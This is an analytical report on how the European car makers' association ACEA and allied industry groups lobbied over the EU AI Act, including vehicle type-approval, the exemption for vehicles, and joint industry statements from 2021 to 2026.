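# ACEA and the EU AI Act: the European car makers' position papers and lobbying, 2021 to 2023

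## How EU law approves vehicles, and what the 2021 AI Act proposal said about them

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, known by its French acronym ACEA, is the main lobbying group for companies that make cars, vans, trucks and buses in Europe. From April 2021 to December 2023 it lobbied EU institutions over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt the Commission's proposals, and they reached agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. It is now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

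A new car model cannot go on sale in the EU until a public authority has approved it. ACEA's central argument was that rules for the AI inside a car therefore belong in vehicle law, and that the AI Act should not regulate the same car a second time. The strength of this argument depends on what the approval system covers and on how the Commission's draft already treated vehicles.

### Who ACEA spoke for

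Volkswagen, BMW and Renault belonged to ACEA throughout the negotiations, as did the European arms of Toyota and Hyundai and truck makers such as DAF. Two large members left partway through. Stellantis, the group behind Fiat, Citroën, Opel and Jeep, announced in June 2022 that it would leave by the end of the year. *Stellantis to leave ACEA auto manufacturers association by year-end* (Reuters, 2022) described the move as part of a shift away from traditional lobbying. Volvo Cars (a separate company from the truck maker Volvo Group) followed in July, saying that its sustainability strategy was "not fully aligned with ACEA's positioning and way of working" (Euronews, 2022). According to *Volvo exits Europe auto lobby group over sustainability stance* (Schmidt, 2022), the two companies together accounted for about a quarter of European car sales. Most of those sales were Stellantis's.

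Neither company gave AI as a reason for leaving. Bloomberg's *Europe's Auto Lobby Exits Reflect Fault Lines in EV Transition* (2022) treated the departures as a sign of a split over electric cars. Stellantis left on 1 January 2023, according to ANSA's *Stellantis to return to ACEA, association of EU carmakers* (2024), which reported that the company would apply to rejoin. Stellantis was therefore still a member when the Council fixed its negotiating position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, but not when the three institutions negotiated the final text in 2023, so ACEA had a weaker claim to speak for the industry by then than it had in 2021.

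### Type-approval, step by step

The European Union's basic law on vehicle approval is *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and their trailers. Article 3 defines type-approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements. The authority approves a design, and the manufacturer then builds copies of it.

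Each member state appoints an approval authority, which in Germany is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. The authority designates laboratories and inspection bodies, called "technical services", to do the testing. The testers and the certifier are therefore usually different bodies, and neither is the manufacturer. A car maker can obtain certificates for individual systems and components first and then an approval for the whole vehicle, or it can seek the whole approval in a single operation. It must then ensure that the cars it produces continue to match the approved type, and issue a certificate of conformity for each car declaring that it does. Other member states must admit the car to their markets, with exceptions for cases such as serious risks.

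That regulation sets the procedure, but most of the technical requirements are in other laws listed in its Annex II. The main one for safety is *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, which has applied since July 2022. It requires, among other equipment, systems that warn a drowsy driver and, in cars and vans, systems that keep the vehicle in its lane or brake in an emergency. For each of these systems, the law sets one date from which authorities must refuse approval to new types without it, and a second date from which they must refuse to register any new vehicle without it.

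Lower-level rules set the detailed requirements. Some of these are in United Nations vehicle regulations, and an approval under one of the listed UN regulations counts as an EU approval. The Commission writes much of the rest through delegated and implementing acts. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it, and Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act sets uniform procedures and specifications, and a committee of national representatives votes on the draft.

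These approval rules apply whether or not a system contains AI. The General Safety Regulation defines an advanced emergency braking system as one that can automatically detect a potential collision and activate the brakes to avoid or soften it. A system can fit that definition whether it uses radar with hand-written rules or a camera with a neural network.

Under Article 8 of the EU's approval regulation, each member state must have market surveillance authorities that work separately from the approval authority and test vehicles already on the market. They must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country the year before, and never fewer than five. They can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. The Commission also runs tests, but may not use the technical service that did the original approval test. If a vehicle does not conform,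 or its approval rested on incorrect data, the manufacturer must immediately correct the fault, withdraw the product or recall it, and the approval authority can cancel the approval.

ACEA is therefore right that vehicles face independent testing and certification by public authorities before sale, and further checks afterwards. Whether those tests and checks cover the same things as the AI Act is a separate question.

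### Two lists of products

Most other products reach the EU market under a different model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The legislator sets essential safety requirements, technical standards fill in the detail, and the manufacturer is responsible for showing that its product complies. The manufacturer usually assesses less risky products itself, but for riskier ones it must bring in an independent assessor, called a "notified body". It then puts the CE mark on the product. Machinery, toys and medical devices follow this model, but cars do not. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the commentary that accompanied the AI Act proposal, uses an older term for the legislation on cars and aviation, "Old Approach".

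The Commission built the AI Act on the NLF model, CE mark included. Its main duties attach to "high-risk" AI systems, and for AI in products Article 6(1) of the European Commission's proposal sets two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The AI system is intended as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex II of the proposal.
- Under that law, the product has to pass a conformity assessment by a third party before it goes on the market.

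Article 3(14) defines a safety component broadly, as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system that meets both conditions would have to comply with Chapter 2 of Title III, which covers risk management (Article 9), training data (Article 10), technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 11 to 15). Companies could be fined up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, or up to 6% or €30 million for breaching the data rules, whichever is higher in each case.

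Annex II has two sections, and the proposal's treatment of vehicles depends almost entirely on their being listed in the second. Section A lists twelve NLF laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The AI Act would apply directly to these products, but the Commission meant to fold it into their existing checks, so that one assessment and, under Article 11(2), one set of technical documents would cover both laws. Section B lists eight other laws. Two cover motor vehicles, Regulation 2018/858 and the General Safety Regulation, and the rest cover aviation, railways, ships' equipment, tractors and motorcycles.

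Under Article 2(2), "only Article 84 of this Regulation shall apply" to high-risk AI systems that are safety components of Section B products, or are such products themselves. Article 84 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Act periodically and, if necessary, propose amendments, but places no duty on manufacturers. A car maker would therefore not have to meet the AI Act's risk management or data governance requirements for its braking software, and could not be fined under the Act over it.

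Article 2(2) refers to "high-risk AI systems" in vehicles and then exempts them from the obligations that would otherwise follow, so the Commission evidently thought that AI in cars could meet the high-risk test in Article 6(1). The exemption covers only high-risk systems that are safety components or whole products, not all AI in cars. On a plain reading, a voice assistant in the dashboard stays within the AI Act and would be subject to the light duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

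### The indirect route

In its memorandum on the proposal, the European Commission states that the Act "would not directly apply" to cars, but that the requirements for high-risk systems will have to be taken into account in later rules under the vehicle laws. Two articles near the end of the proposal amend the vehicle laws to require this.

Article 80 adds a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858. When the Commission adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) concerning AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". Article 82 adds a matching paragraph to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, for implementing acts under Article 11(2). The AI Act's requirements are meant to reach cars through vehicle legislation, with the existing approval authorities and technical services enforcing them. Recital 29,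 one of the introductory paragraphs explaining the law's purpose, states that this should happen "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". This was a favourable starting point for ACEA, which wanted AI in vehicles to be regulated through vehicle law.

It was still not a full exemption, because the word "shall" binds the Commission. If the Commission wrote approval rules for the perception software of self-driving cars, it would have to consider, for example, Article 10's requirement that training data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A version of that requirement could become a condition of type-approval. A manufacturer that failed to meet it could not sell the car, which is arguably a harsher sanction than a fine.

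This route has weaknesses, though. Taking a requirement into account is less than applying it, so the Commission could consider the data rules and adopt something weaker. The proposal also sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt any such vehicle rules. The route covers only Chapter 2, not the separate obligations on providers in Chapter 3.

The two articles also cover less than the recital and the memorandum suggest. Article 82 amends Article 11 of the European Union's General Safety Regulation, which deals only with automated vehicles, those that can drive themselves for at least certain periods without continuous supervision by a driver. The Commission's powers over driver assistance in ordinary cars come from other provisions, such as Article 7(6), which the proposal does not amend. Article 80 also affects only a limited power, under Article 5(3) of the regulation it amends, to introduce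 and update references in the list of laws that vehicles must satisfy. Recital 29 refers to "any relevant future delegated or implementing acts", but a recital cannot create an obligation that is not in the articles.

### One car maker, three AI systems

For example, a single car maker might use AI to detect pedestrians for emergency braking, to stop a factory robot when a worker comes too close, and to rank job applicants.

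Article 7(2) of the General Safety Regulation requires emergency braking in cars and vans, introduced in two phases. The first covers obstacles and moving vehicles, and the second adds pedestrians and cyclists. Authorities must refuse to approve new vehicle types without braking for pedestrians and cyclists from 7 July 2024, and must refuse to register any new car without it from 7 July 2026. The driver must be able to override the system, and it must switch back on each time the car starts. A technical service tests the system and the approval authority certifies the result.

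Under the AI Act proposal, the detector is clearly a safety component, and its product falls under Section B, so Article 2(2) removes every direct duty. The indirect route is also weak here. If the Commission revised the braking specifications under Article 7(6), recital 29 would encourage it to consider the AI Act's requirements, but Article 82 would not oblige it to. If the same detector were in a self-driving car, its specifications would come under Article 11, and Article 82 would then require the Commission to consider those requirements.

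A robot that builds cars is machinery, which falls under Section A. It is not part of a car, so vehicle law and Article 2(2) do not apply to it. The software that stops the robot's arm is a safety component, which satisfies the first condition of Article 6(1). The second condition depends on whether machinery law requires a third-party assessment for that kind of robot. This was unsettled in April 2021, because the Commission had proposed a new Machinery Regulation on the same day as the AI Act. If an assessment is required, the AI Act applies directly and in full, and the assessor checks the Act's requirements together with those of machinery law.

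The robot's manufacturer would then normally be responsible, because under recital 55 the maker of a finished product has the duties of the AI provider when the AI comes to market only as part of that product. A car maker that bought the robot would be a "user", with lighter obligations, unless it developed the safety software itself and put it into service under its own name, in which case it would be the provider.

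Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Article 6(2) of the European Commission's proposal, which adds a second group of high-risk systems, listed by use in Annex III. Point 4 of that list includes AI for screening applications and evaluating candidates. Annex II is irrelevant because no product safety law governs this software. In recital 36, the Commission justifies the listing by the effect on people's careers and livelihoods. The full set of high-risk requirements applies, as it would in any other industry. The provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor, and registers the system in a public EU database. The car maker is the provider if it built the tool, or had it built, for use under its own name. Otherwise it is a user.

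## What ACEA's own papers asked for, and whether the double regulation argument holds

ACEA set out what it wanted from AI regulation in a position paper, *Artificial intelligence in the automobile industry*, published in the autumn or winter of 2020, before the Commission had proposed a law. By late 2020 the Commission had announced an AI law for all industries, due in early 2021. It was also considering changes to EU rules on product safety, liability, machinery and intellectual property.

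According to *Position Paper*, a summary on the European self-driving vehicle website Connected Automated Driving, the paper aimed to give EU policymakers recommendations for a "proportionate and flexible" framework and to describe how the industry used AI, emphasizing its strategic value. ACEA saw potential for AI in factories, but more in the vehicles themselves, where it already saw a role for AI in driver assistance and expected AI to advance automated driving. It predicted that widespread use would make transport safer, cleaner, more efficient and more reliable.

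ACEA wanted a "sectoral and light-touch approach" to AI, a phrase quoted by the technology lawyer Nils Lölfing in *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*. These are two separate requests. A sectoral approach determines which law contains the rules and which authority enforces them, while a light-touch approach keeps the rules few or undemanding. Vehicle law is sectoral, but it is hardly light, because certification is compulsory. If ACEA's case is that vehicles already face strict checks, that supports the sectoral request but gives no reason for light rules.

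A sectoral approach built on vehicle law would also have left out the factory AI that the paper described.

### After the proposal

ACEA's own views after the negotiations began are much harder to trace. No ACEA position paper on the AI Act has been found, nor any ACEA submission on the proposal or on the 2020 White Paper, the discussion document that preceded it, though the Commission's "Have your say" website may hold such a submission. The specific changes ACEA requested in its own name, and when it requested them, are therefore unknown.

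ACEA did write detailed papers on other digital laws. ACEA's *Proposal for a Data Act* (May 2022) opens with key recommendations on the EU's planned rules for sharing data from connected products, then covers product design and consumers' access to data. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the Data Act would apply directly to connected cars, whereas the AI Act proposal had already exempted most of the AI that car makers cared about. ACEA may have had less to ask for on the AI Act, or may have preferred to ask in meetings and joint papers.

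The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), dated 29 March, lists ACEA among thirteen bodies that gave input to the committee's rapporteur, the Maltese MEP Josianne Cutajar. The others included Google, Airbus, the European consumer organisation BEUC and two Commission departments. The list does not record what any of them told her. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, ACEA also signed a joint paper with thirteen other organisations urging Parliament to stay close to the Commission's text.

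As for the phrase "double regulation", ACEA does not appear to have used it in these years. The German car industry association did, in VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* of July 2023. It is still a convenient name for the argument behind ACEA's call for a sectoral approach, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Public authorities already check vehicles, including the AI inside them, before sale.
2. A second set of rules and checks for the same AI would add cost and could contradict the first.
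3. Requirements for AI in vehicles therefore belong in vehicle law and not in the AI Act.

Cutajar made a similar case in the European Parliament draft, where she warned of "double/conflicting obligations" and wanted transport law to prevail over the AI Act. The draft had thirteen contributors, so her wording may not have come from ACEA.

The double regulation argument holds only if the existing checks cover the same risks as the AI Act and the Act imposes a second check on vehicles. The Commission's proposal mostly did not impose one.

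### What vehicle approval covered, and what it missed

The two sets of rules overlap most clearly on cybersecurity, which VDA used as its example. Article 15 of the AI Act proposal requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter how they work. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022, already requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks. Article 15 also specifically covers attacks peculiar to machine learning, such as corrupting the training data, but approval authorities could add those to their existing review, so a separate cybersecurity assessment under the AI Act would achieve little.

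Accuracy is also partly covered. A technical service tests whether emergency braking works, and the test is the same whether or not the software contains a neural network. But a test can include only a limited number of situations. According to slides from a December 2021 presentation, published by the ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, type-approval testing already addresses "(some of the)" risks of harm. That qualification seems to me to apply to the whole system, and the industry's case is weaker wherever it leaves the qualification out.

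The General Safety Regulation and the AI Act proposal both require logging, but for different purposes. The regulation requires event data recorders, which store information such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems from shortly before a collision until just after it. Article 12 of the proposal requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, so that people can trace how the systems behaved. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps clear, the event data recorder will normally keep nothing, although an engineer looking for faults in the detector would want to know about the failure.

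The largest gap concerns training data. Article 10 of the proposal governs how developers collect and prepare the data and check it for bias and other shortcomings. Neither of the two main vehicle regulations has an equivalent. A detector could pass its track test and still perform badly with wheelchair users if few of them appeared in its training images. An approval authority that looks only at the test result would have no reason to notice.

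The industry can answer that regulators should judge the finished product and leave the method to engineers. In May 2023 the car makers' international federation presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) to a UN working group and said that existing vehicle regulations remained effective for AI "as currently used in vehicles". An ITU expert praised the paper for describing good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. Freezing matters because type-approval certifies a fixed design. The test result remains informative if the software doesn't change after the technical service tests it. It would be less informative for a system that kept learning after sale, a case that Article 15 of the AI Act proposal specifically addresses.

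Judging the product alone works better for emergency braking than for self-driving. A braking system has one task, and a laboratory can stage a reasonable sample of the situations it will face. A self-driving car faces far more variety than any track can reproduce, so evidence about how its developers chose their data is more useful. Lölfing accepts that representative data matters especially for such cars, because they have to work in all kinds of weather, visibility and road conditions, but he objects to an absolute standard. Training can involve petabytes of data, and he would let regulators tolerate some gaps in it where the benefits, such as fewer accidents or lower emissions, outweigh them.

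That is a reasonable objection to the proposal's wording, which required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". No large collection of road images could literally meet that standard. Cutajar proposed softening the matching recital in the European Parliament draft, so that data would be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The bad wording was a reason to reword the data rule, but it does not show that vehicle law already contained a better one.

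Fundamental rights are the hardest to fit into a system designed around road safety. Vehicle law does protect privacy in places. The General Safety Regulation bars systems that monitor a driver's drowsiness or attention from passing their data to third parties, and requires them to delete it immediately after processing. But neither main vehicle regulation requires a manufacturer to check whether such a system works equally well for drivers with different faces. Cutajar welcomed fingerprint or retina scans to unlock cars and biometric sensors to detect stress or drunkenness, while asking for strong protection of the data. Lölfing doubts that facial recognition for unlocking a car should count as high-risk, since phones use it routinely. The comparison is fair for a lock that fails occasionally, but less fair for a sensor that might wrongly identify a driver as drunk.

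Vehicle law for self-driving cars was also unfinished when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) commented that November on a second draft of the EU's approval rules for automated driving systems, and the Commission did not adopt the rules until August 2022. The claim that authorities already checked vehicles was therefore well founded for ordinary cars at the time of the proposal, but much weaker for the cars that would depend most on AI.

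Critics of light regulation might also ask who checks compliance. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to the White Paper in its *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, urging the Commission to keep mandatory assessments of high-risk AI by independent testing centres and "not water it down". The centre was writing about AI in general. Car makers have a good reply, because vehicle law is stronger on independent checks than the AI Act proposal, which lets some providers check their own compliance.

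### Cost and conflict

The proposal did not subject a car's braking software to a second assessment. Cutajar acknowledged in the European Parliament draft that the Commission meant sectoral law to come first, but thought the text needed more detail. The complaint about double regulation was therefore mostly a warning that Parliament or the Council might remove the exemption, or that the Commission might later copy the AI Act's duties into vehicle law without adapting them.

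The cost of a second assessment is uncertain. The Commission estimated in its memorandum that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Those figures are small compared with the cost of developing a new car, but they are averages across industries and apply to each system.

The definition of a safety component could cover many systems. Lölfing, who considers it too broad, points out that an ordinary car has more than 30,000 parts. Software that monitors tyre pressure, oil temperature or battery range might qualify. He would exclude comfort functions, infotainment, vehicle warnings and minor driving automation. Excluding infotainment is easier to accept than excluding warnings, because an infotainment screen seldom endangers anyone, while a warning that fails to sound might.

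The human oversight requirement is the best evidence that the two sets of rules could conflict. Article 14 of the proposal requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. In an ordinary car, the driver can override emergency braking, which partly meets this requirement. In a self-driving car, the software makes most decisions too quickly for anyone to review them, and Lölfing thinks the occupants could hardly oversee it continuously. They will also pay less attention as the car takes over more of the driving. He suggests telling them clearly what the car is doing and teaching them when to intervene.

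Cutajar went further in the European Parliament draft. She would have lifted the duty wherever "human supervision compromises the safety" of the system, and let EU and international standards determine when a person may take back control in an emergency. The problem is real, since a frightened passenger who grabs the wheel could cause a crash that the software was about to avoid. But her exception leaves open who would decide that supervision is unsafe. If the manufacturer decides, it could excuse itself from the duty.

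The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Article 14 requires oversight measures "as appropriate to the circumstances", which leaves room to treat a car differently from software that ranks job applicants. Vehicle regulators are better placed to work out what is appropriate at motorway speed than an authority responsible for AI in every industry, which is a good argument for having them write and enforce the detailed rules.

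### Where the rules belong, and what they contain

Even if car makers won the argument that vehicle law should apply instead of the AI Act, vehicle regulators could adopt equally strict rules on training data, logging and oversight. The Commission's indirect route pointed towards this, and Lölfing warned manufacturers that it could significantly affect how they develop self-driving cars. To get lighter rules, ACEA also needed to argue that particular AI Act duties were unnecessary or unsuitable for vehicles.

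Cutajar proposed a new recital in the European Parliament draft that would apply the AI Act to high-risk transport AI only where sectoral law did not already cover it. Read literally, this would have applied the Act wherever vehicle law had gaps, including on training data. Yet another of her amendments kept the article that exempted vehicles from the Act's direct duties, whether or not vehicle law had gaps. A car maker would naturally prefer the exemption, but the complaint about duplication supports only the recital, because the Act cannot duplicate vehicle law where vehicle law has no rule.

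She also proposed replacing "interfering" with "overlapping" in recital 29's commitment to leave existing vehicle authorities and procedures alone. The Commission can add a data requirement to type-approval without interfering with the authority that grants the approval, but it is less clear whether it can do so without any overlap. Manufacturers could have used the new word to resist additions on any subject that vehicle law already touched.

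Leaving AI to vehicle law also risks delay. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) still described the AI Act's obligations for motor vehicles as a future step, to follow once the Commission had updated the relevant sectoral laws. Until then, a manufacturer follows one set of approval rules for its braking software, and those rules may contain no requirement on training data.

The complaint about overlapping rules is stronger for the factories that ACEA described in 2020. DIGITALEUROPE notes that the AI Act's requirements for machinery apply in parallel with the existing product rules. Moving AI requirements into vehicle law would not help the maker of a factory robot or the car maker that buys it.

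## Joint statements and allied industry associations

ACEA's most visible intervention in the negotiations was a joint statement of 23 February 2023, signed with thirteen other organisations. EuroCommerce's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) contains the full text. The signatories included software companies, insurers and makers of garden machinery. A week later, MedTech Europe (2023), the medical technology association and a fellow signatory, confirmed that they were writing to members of the European Parliament.

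Parliament's lead negotiators were then working on a compromise text. The signatories praised their "constructive spirit" but feared that Parliament would depart significantly from the Commission's proposal. Any new requirement, they wrote, should take account of technical feasibility, legal certainty and the ability of developers and users to comply. They wanted an AI Act that:

1. keeps the risk-based approach of the proposal and defines "high-risk" to match it;
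2. allocates responsibilities properly along the value chain, and leaves companies free to do so by contract;
3. includes only truly high-risk uses in Annex III;
4. defines AI in a way that industry recognises, in line with the OECD's work, and leaves out tools that are not AI;
5. makes clear how the Act applies outside the EU and affects the EU's international partners;
6. neither overlaps with existing legislation nor creates competing obligations;
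7. avoids uncertainty for investment, trade and innovation.

They also asked Parliament, twice, to take more time. It adopted its position on 14 June, less than four months later.

The statement does not mention vehicles or type-approval, apart from ACEA's name in the list of signatories. The sixth principle is closest to ACEA's own argument, but it is much vaguer. The signatories did not specify whether the law should avoid overlap by exempting a product, merging two sets of checks or aligning the wording of two sets of rules.

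Car makers still had reasons to sign. A general appeal to stay close to the Commission's proposal would help protect the exemption for vehicles without drawing attention to it. The content of the high-risk duties mattered too, because later vehicle rules could extend them to cars. Car companies also use AI outside cars, including hiring software, which Annex III covers.

ACEA does not appear to have explained its signature, so all of this is inference. It is consistent with how the German car industry association (VDA) acted in July 2023, when it backed the exemption for vehicles but still listed thirteen points it wanted adjusted in the Act. For example, VDA objected to a definition of AI that might cover ordinary vehicle software.

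### Makers of machinery and medical devices

On 30 September 2022, twelve associations published a joint statement on how the AI Act should fit with the New Legislative Framework, the CE-marking model for product safety. The signatories represented makers of machine tools, household appliances, furniture, weighing instruments, medical devices and similar products. ACEA did not sign, but this does not indicate disagreement, because cars fall outside the framework. Its members did have an interest as customers. MedTech Europe's *The AI Act needs to go hand in hand with sectoral legislation* (2022) includes machinery and tools used in the automotive sector among the products at risk.

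Four of the twelve signed the February 2023 text with ACEA: CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden machinery), Euralarm (fire and security equipment) and MedTech Europe. Two of its seven principles, freedom to allocate responsibilities by contract and an end to duplicate requirements, were already in the September statement. The software lobby BSA had campaigned that same week for a risk-based approach. The February text seems to combine these demands and contains nothing specific to cars. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that ACEA joined a campaign other industries had started.

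The machinery and medical device makers had a more immediate complaint than ACEA because their products are in Section A, so the high-risk duties would apply to them directly. MedTech Europe (2021) warned in August 2021 that any medical device software would count as high-risk, since most of it needs an assessment by a notified body. The AI Act's rules on risk management, quality management and technical documentation covered the same themes as EU device law but differed in the details, so a manufacturer might end up with two notified bodies and two sets of documents for one device. The association accepted that the Commission did not intend this, but feared that misaligned wording would cause it.

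By December 2022, MedTech Europe had more specific examples. In *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* (2022), it pointed out that the AI Act and device law would classify the same device by different risk scales. It also argued that excessive human oversight could upset the balance of benefit and risk that device law requires, and make some devices malfunction. Another problem was the shortage of assessors. The association's chief executive, Serge Bernasconi, had already called notified bodies the biggest bottleneck under device law alone.

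Machine makers could not tell which of their products the AI Act would cover, because that depended on a new machinery law still under negotiation. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, negotiators had separated the two proposals.

CECIMO lobbied on both the draft machinery law and the AI Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* rejected a "High-Risk" label for machine tools under the machinery law, because CECIMO thought the label would mislead customers and hurt manufacturers' reputations. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Machine Tools* (2023) asked that only safety-relevant components count as high-risk if machinery had to stay in the AI Act. CECIMO also wanted more manufacturers to be free to declare their own conformity, because outside assessment is costly and over 80% of the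 companies it represents are small or medium-sized.

The car makers could argue that vehicle law was enough because a public authority certifies every new model. That argument relied on outside checks, so it offered little support for CECIMO's request to have fewer of them. Both positions were still consistent with the principle that new rules should not overlap with existing law, which may explain why such different industries signed the same statement.

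### Suppliers, the German car industry and the UN forum

The parts suppliers' association, CLEPA, set out the automotive case in more detail than ACEA did. In its December 2020 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, CLEPA supported a law on high-risk AI that would apply across industries, with the technical requirements for cars placed in type-approval. It did not want authorities to duplicate certification, testing or market surveillance. It also wanted future UN requirements for automated driving to count as valid AI requirements, so that the EU would not add another layer of rules. CLEPA considered safety the main challenge because, in its view, automotive AI does not typically endanger fundamental rights.

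The paper contradicts itself on training data. In one annex, CLEPA lists data quality, meaning sufficient scope and lack of bias, among its recommended requirements for high-risk systems that use machine learning. In the next, it argues that data quality should not be mandatory, partly because there was no widely agreed tool for measuring it. Manufacturers would only have to test their systems on sufficiently broad data and could choose the training data themselves.

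Suppliers and car makers did not agree on everything. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, complained that vehicle manufacturers control car data, which leaves suppliers, repair shops and insurers dependent on them for access. It also wanted vehicle manufacturers, not their suppliers, to be responsible for telling consumers that they are interacting with AI.

CLEPA, the automotive suppliers' association, responded the same day the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, CLEPA judged that the text "goes in the right direction" because automotive products would remain mainly under their own framework, and it asked Parliament and the Council to support that approach.

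VDA, whose members include both manufacturers and suppliers, was less content by July 2023. It still supported the exemption but worried about the indirect route by which the AI Act's requirements would reach vehicle law. It expected this transfer to require "high resource expenditure", and complained of "a lot of bureaucracy" in *European AI Act threatens to complicate development and application of AI* (2023).

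This complaint is awkward for an industry that wanted AI requirements in vehicle law, because VDA was objecting to the work of writing them into it. The association asked for enough flexibility to adjust the requirements along the way. It also suggested that the automotive industry might itself determine which of its components are high-risk, which goes well beyond avoiding a second check.

VDA's test for a safety component was also narrower than CLEPA's test for high-risk AI, which was whether an application can cause injury or death. VDA would have counted only components whose failure endangers people directly. It gave the example of a voice assistant that malfunctions and talks nonsense, so that the driver argues with it and steers into oncoming traffic. VDA did not consider the assistant a safety component, because the accident depended on the driver's reaction. CLEPA would also have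 excluded the assistant, but because it considered infotainment harmless.

VDA wanted third-party assessments only where absolutely necessary. It doubted that testing organisations had the resources to examine AI in vehicles, and proposed independent inspection bodies inside companies. It also differed from the February statement on timing. Once Parliament had settled its position, VDA wanted the negotiators to finish quickly so that companies would have legal certainty.

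CLEPA also worked with OICA, the car makers' international federation, at the United Nations. Their May 2023 paper defending the existing vehicle regulations got a mixed reception in the working party on automated vehicles. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The British expert thought regulators needed to consider the challenges of testing machine learning, and the Japanese expert raised concerns about what happens after deployment. The Commission's expert described difficulties in evaluating the technology and pointed to the benefits of monitoring vehicles in service.

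The session report on the CLEPA and OICA paper also records that OICA presented draft guidelines later that week. Britain said provisions on training data were needed, and Germany asked whether recommendations would be too weak. So some governments doubted that the existing approach was complete, even in the forum where the industry was most comfortable.

OICA's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in July, but by January 2024 the working party had downgraded the guidelines from a "resolution" to a "guidance document". OICA argued for endorsing it, but Canada and the Commission saw no need to at that stage. The UN forum adopted it in June 2024, after the EU had agreed the AI Act, as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Its recommendations include validating AI before deployment and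 not letting updates significantly change certified functions without new certification.

### General-purpose AI, and the return of the alliance in 2026

ACEA was much less visible in the campaign over general-purpose AI, models that can serve many purposes. On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by BSA urged the EU institutions to keep such models out of the Act. BSA (2022) did not name the other nine in its announcement, but Tech Monitor described the group as software industry associations, so ACEA was probably not among them. VDA, which also represents car makers, opposed classifying all general-purpose models as high-risk and did not want excessive obligations to fall on companies that build products on top of them.

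Fifteen associations issued another statement on 29 September 2023, during the trilogues, the final negotiations between the three institutions. BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) lists digital and general business groups, but not ACEA or any other car association. Four of the fifteen (BSA, the technology association ITI, France's AFNUM and Lithuania's INFOBALT) had signed with ACEA in February. They again complained of duplication, this time with laws on online platforms, copyright and data protection rather than product safety. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 27 November, came from information technology associations and dealt with general-purpose AI.

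Medical device makers kept arguing that the AI Act should align with device law. According to Medtech Insight's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?*, this was a key priority in a letter that industry stakeholders sent during the trilogues.

While the EU was revising the Act, ACEA and several of its former co-signatories signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, dated 12 March 2026. It lists 48 signatories, although Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* reported 45 when the statement came out. Six of them had also signed the February 2023 statement: ACEA, AFNUM, CECIMO, INFOBALT, MedTech Europe and the Greek technology federation SEPE. Five of the twelve associations behind the 2022 statement on the New Legislative Framework signed too. CLEPA and VDA did not sign the 2026 statement.

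The signatories complained that companies faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation". They turned the vague principle of 2023 into a specific request that lawmakers move Section A products into Section B. This would give machinery and medical devices the treatment that the Commission had proposed for cars in 2021. The signatories listed automotive companies among those facing difficulties, but their examples of double compliance were machinery, medical technology and radio equipment.

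The technology association DIGITALEUROPE used cars as a precedent in its *Q&A* (2026), published on 9 April. It wrote that nobody argues that AI in cars or aircraft is regulated inconsistently with the rest of the Act. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by DIGITALEUROPE's own account in 2025, the Act's obligations had yet to reach vehicles, so there was little for anyone to call inconsistent.

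The testing and certification industry opposed the move. TÜV AI.Lab had found that eleven of the twelve Section A laws contain no AI-specific requirements, and concluded that moving the products would in effect exempt them. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, and remarked that certifiers get business from mandatory outside assessments.

Its account of the burden is inconsistent. It first claims that manufacturers must run two separate assessments that cannot be merged, then acknowledges that the Act lets a single notified body cover both laws in one procedure. Its better argument is that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act, so many manufacturers might still need two assessors, as MedTech Europe had feared in 2021.

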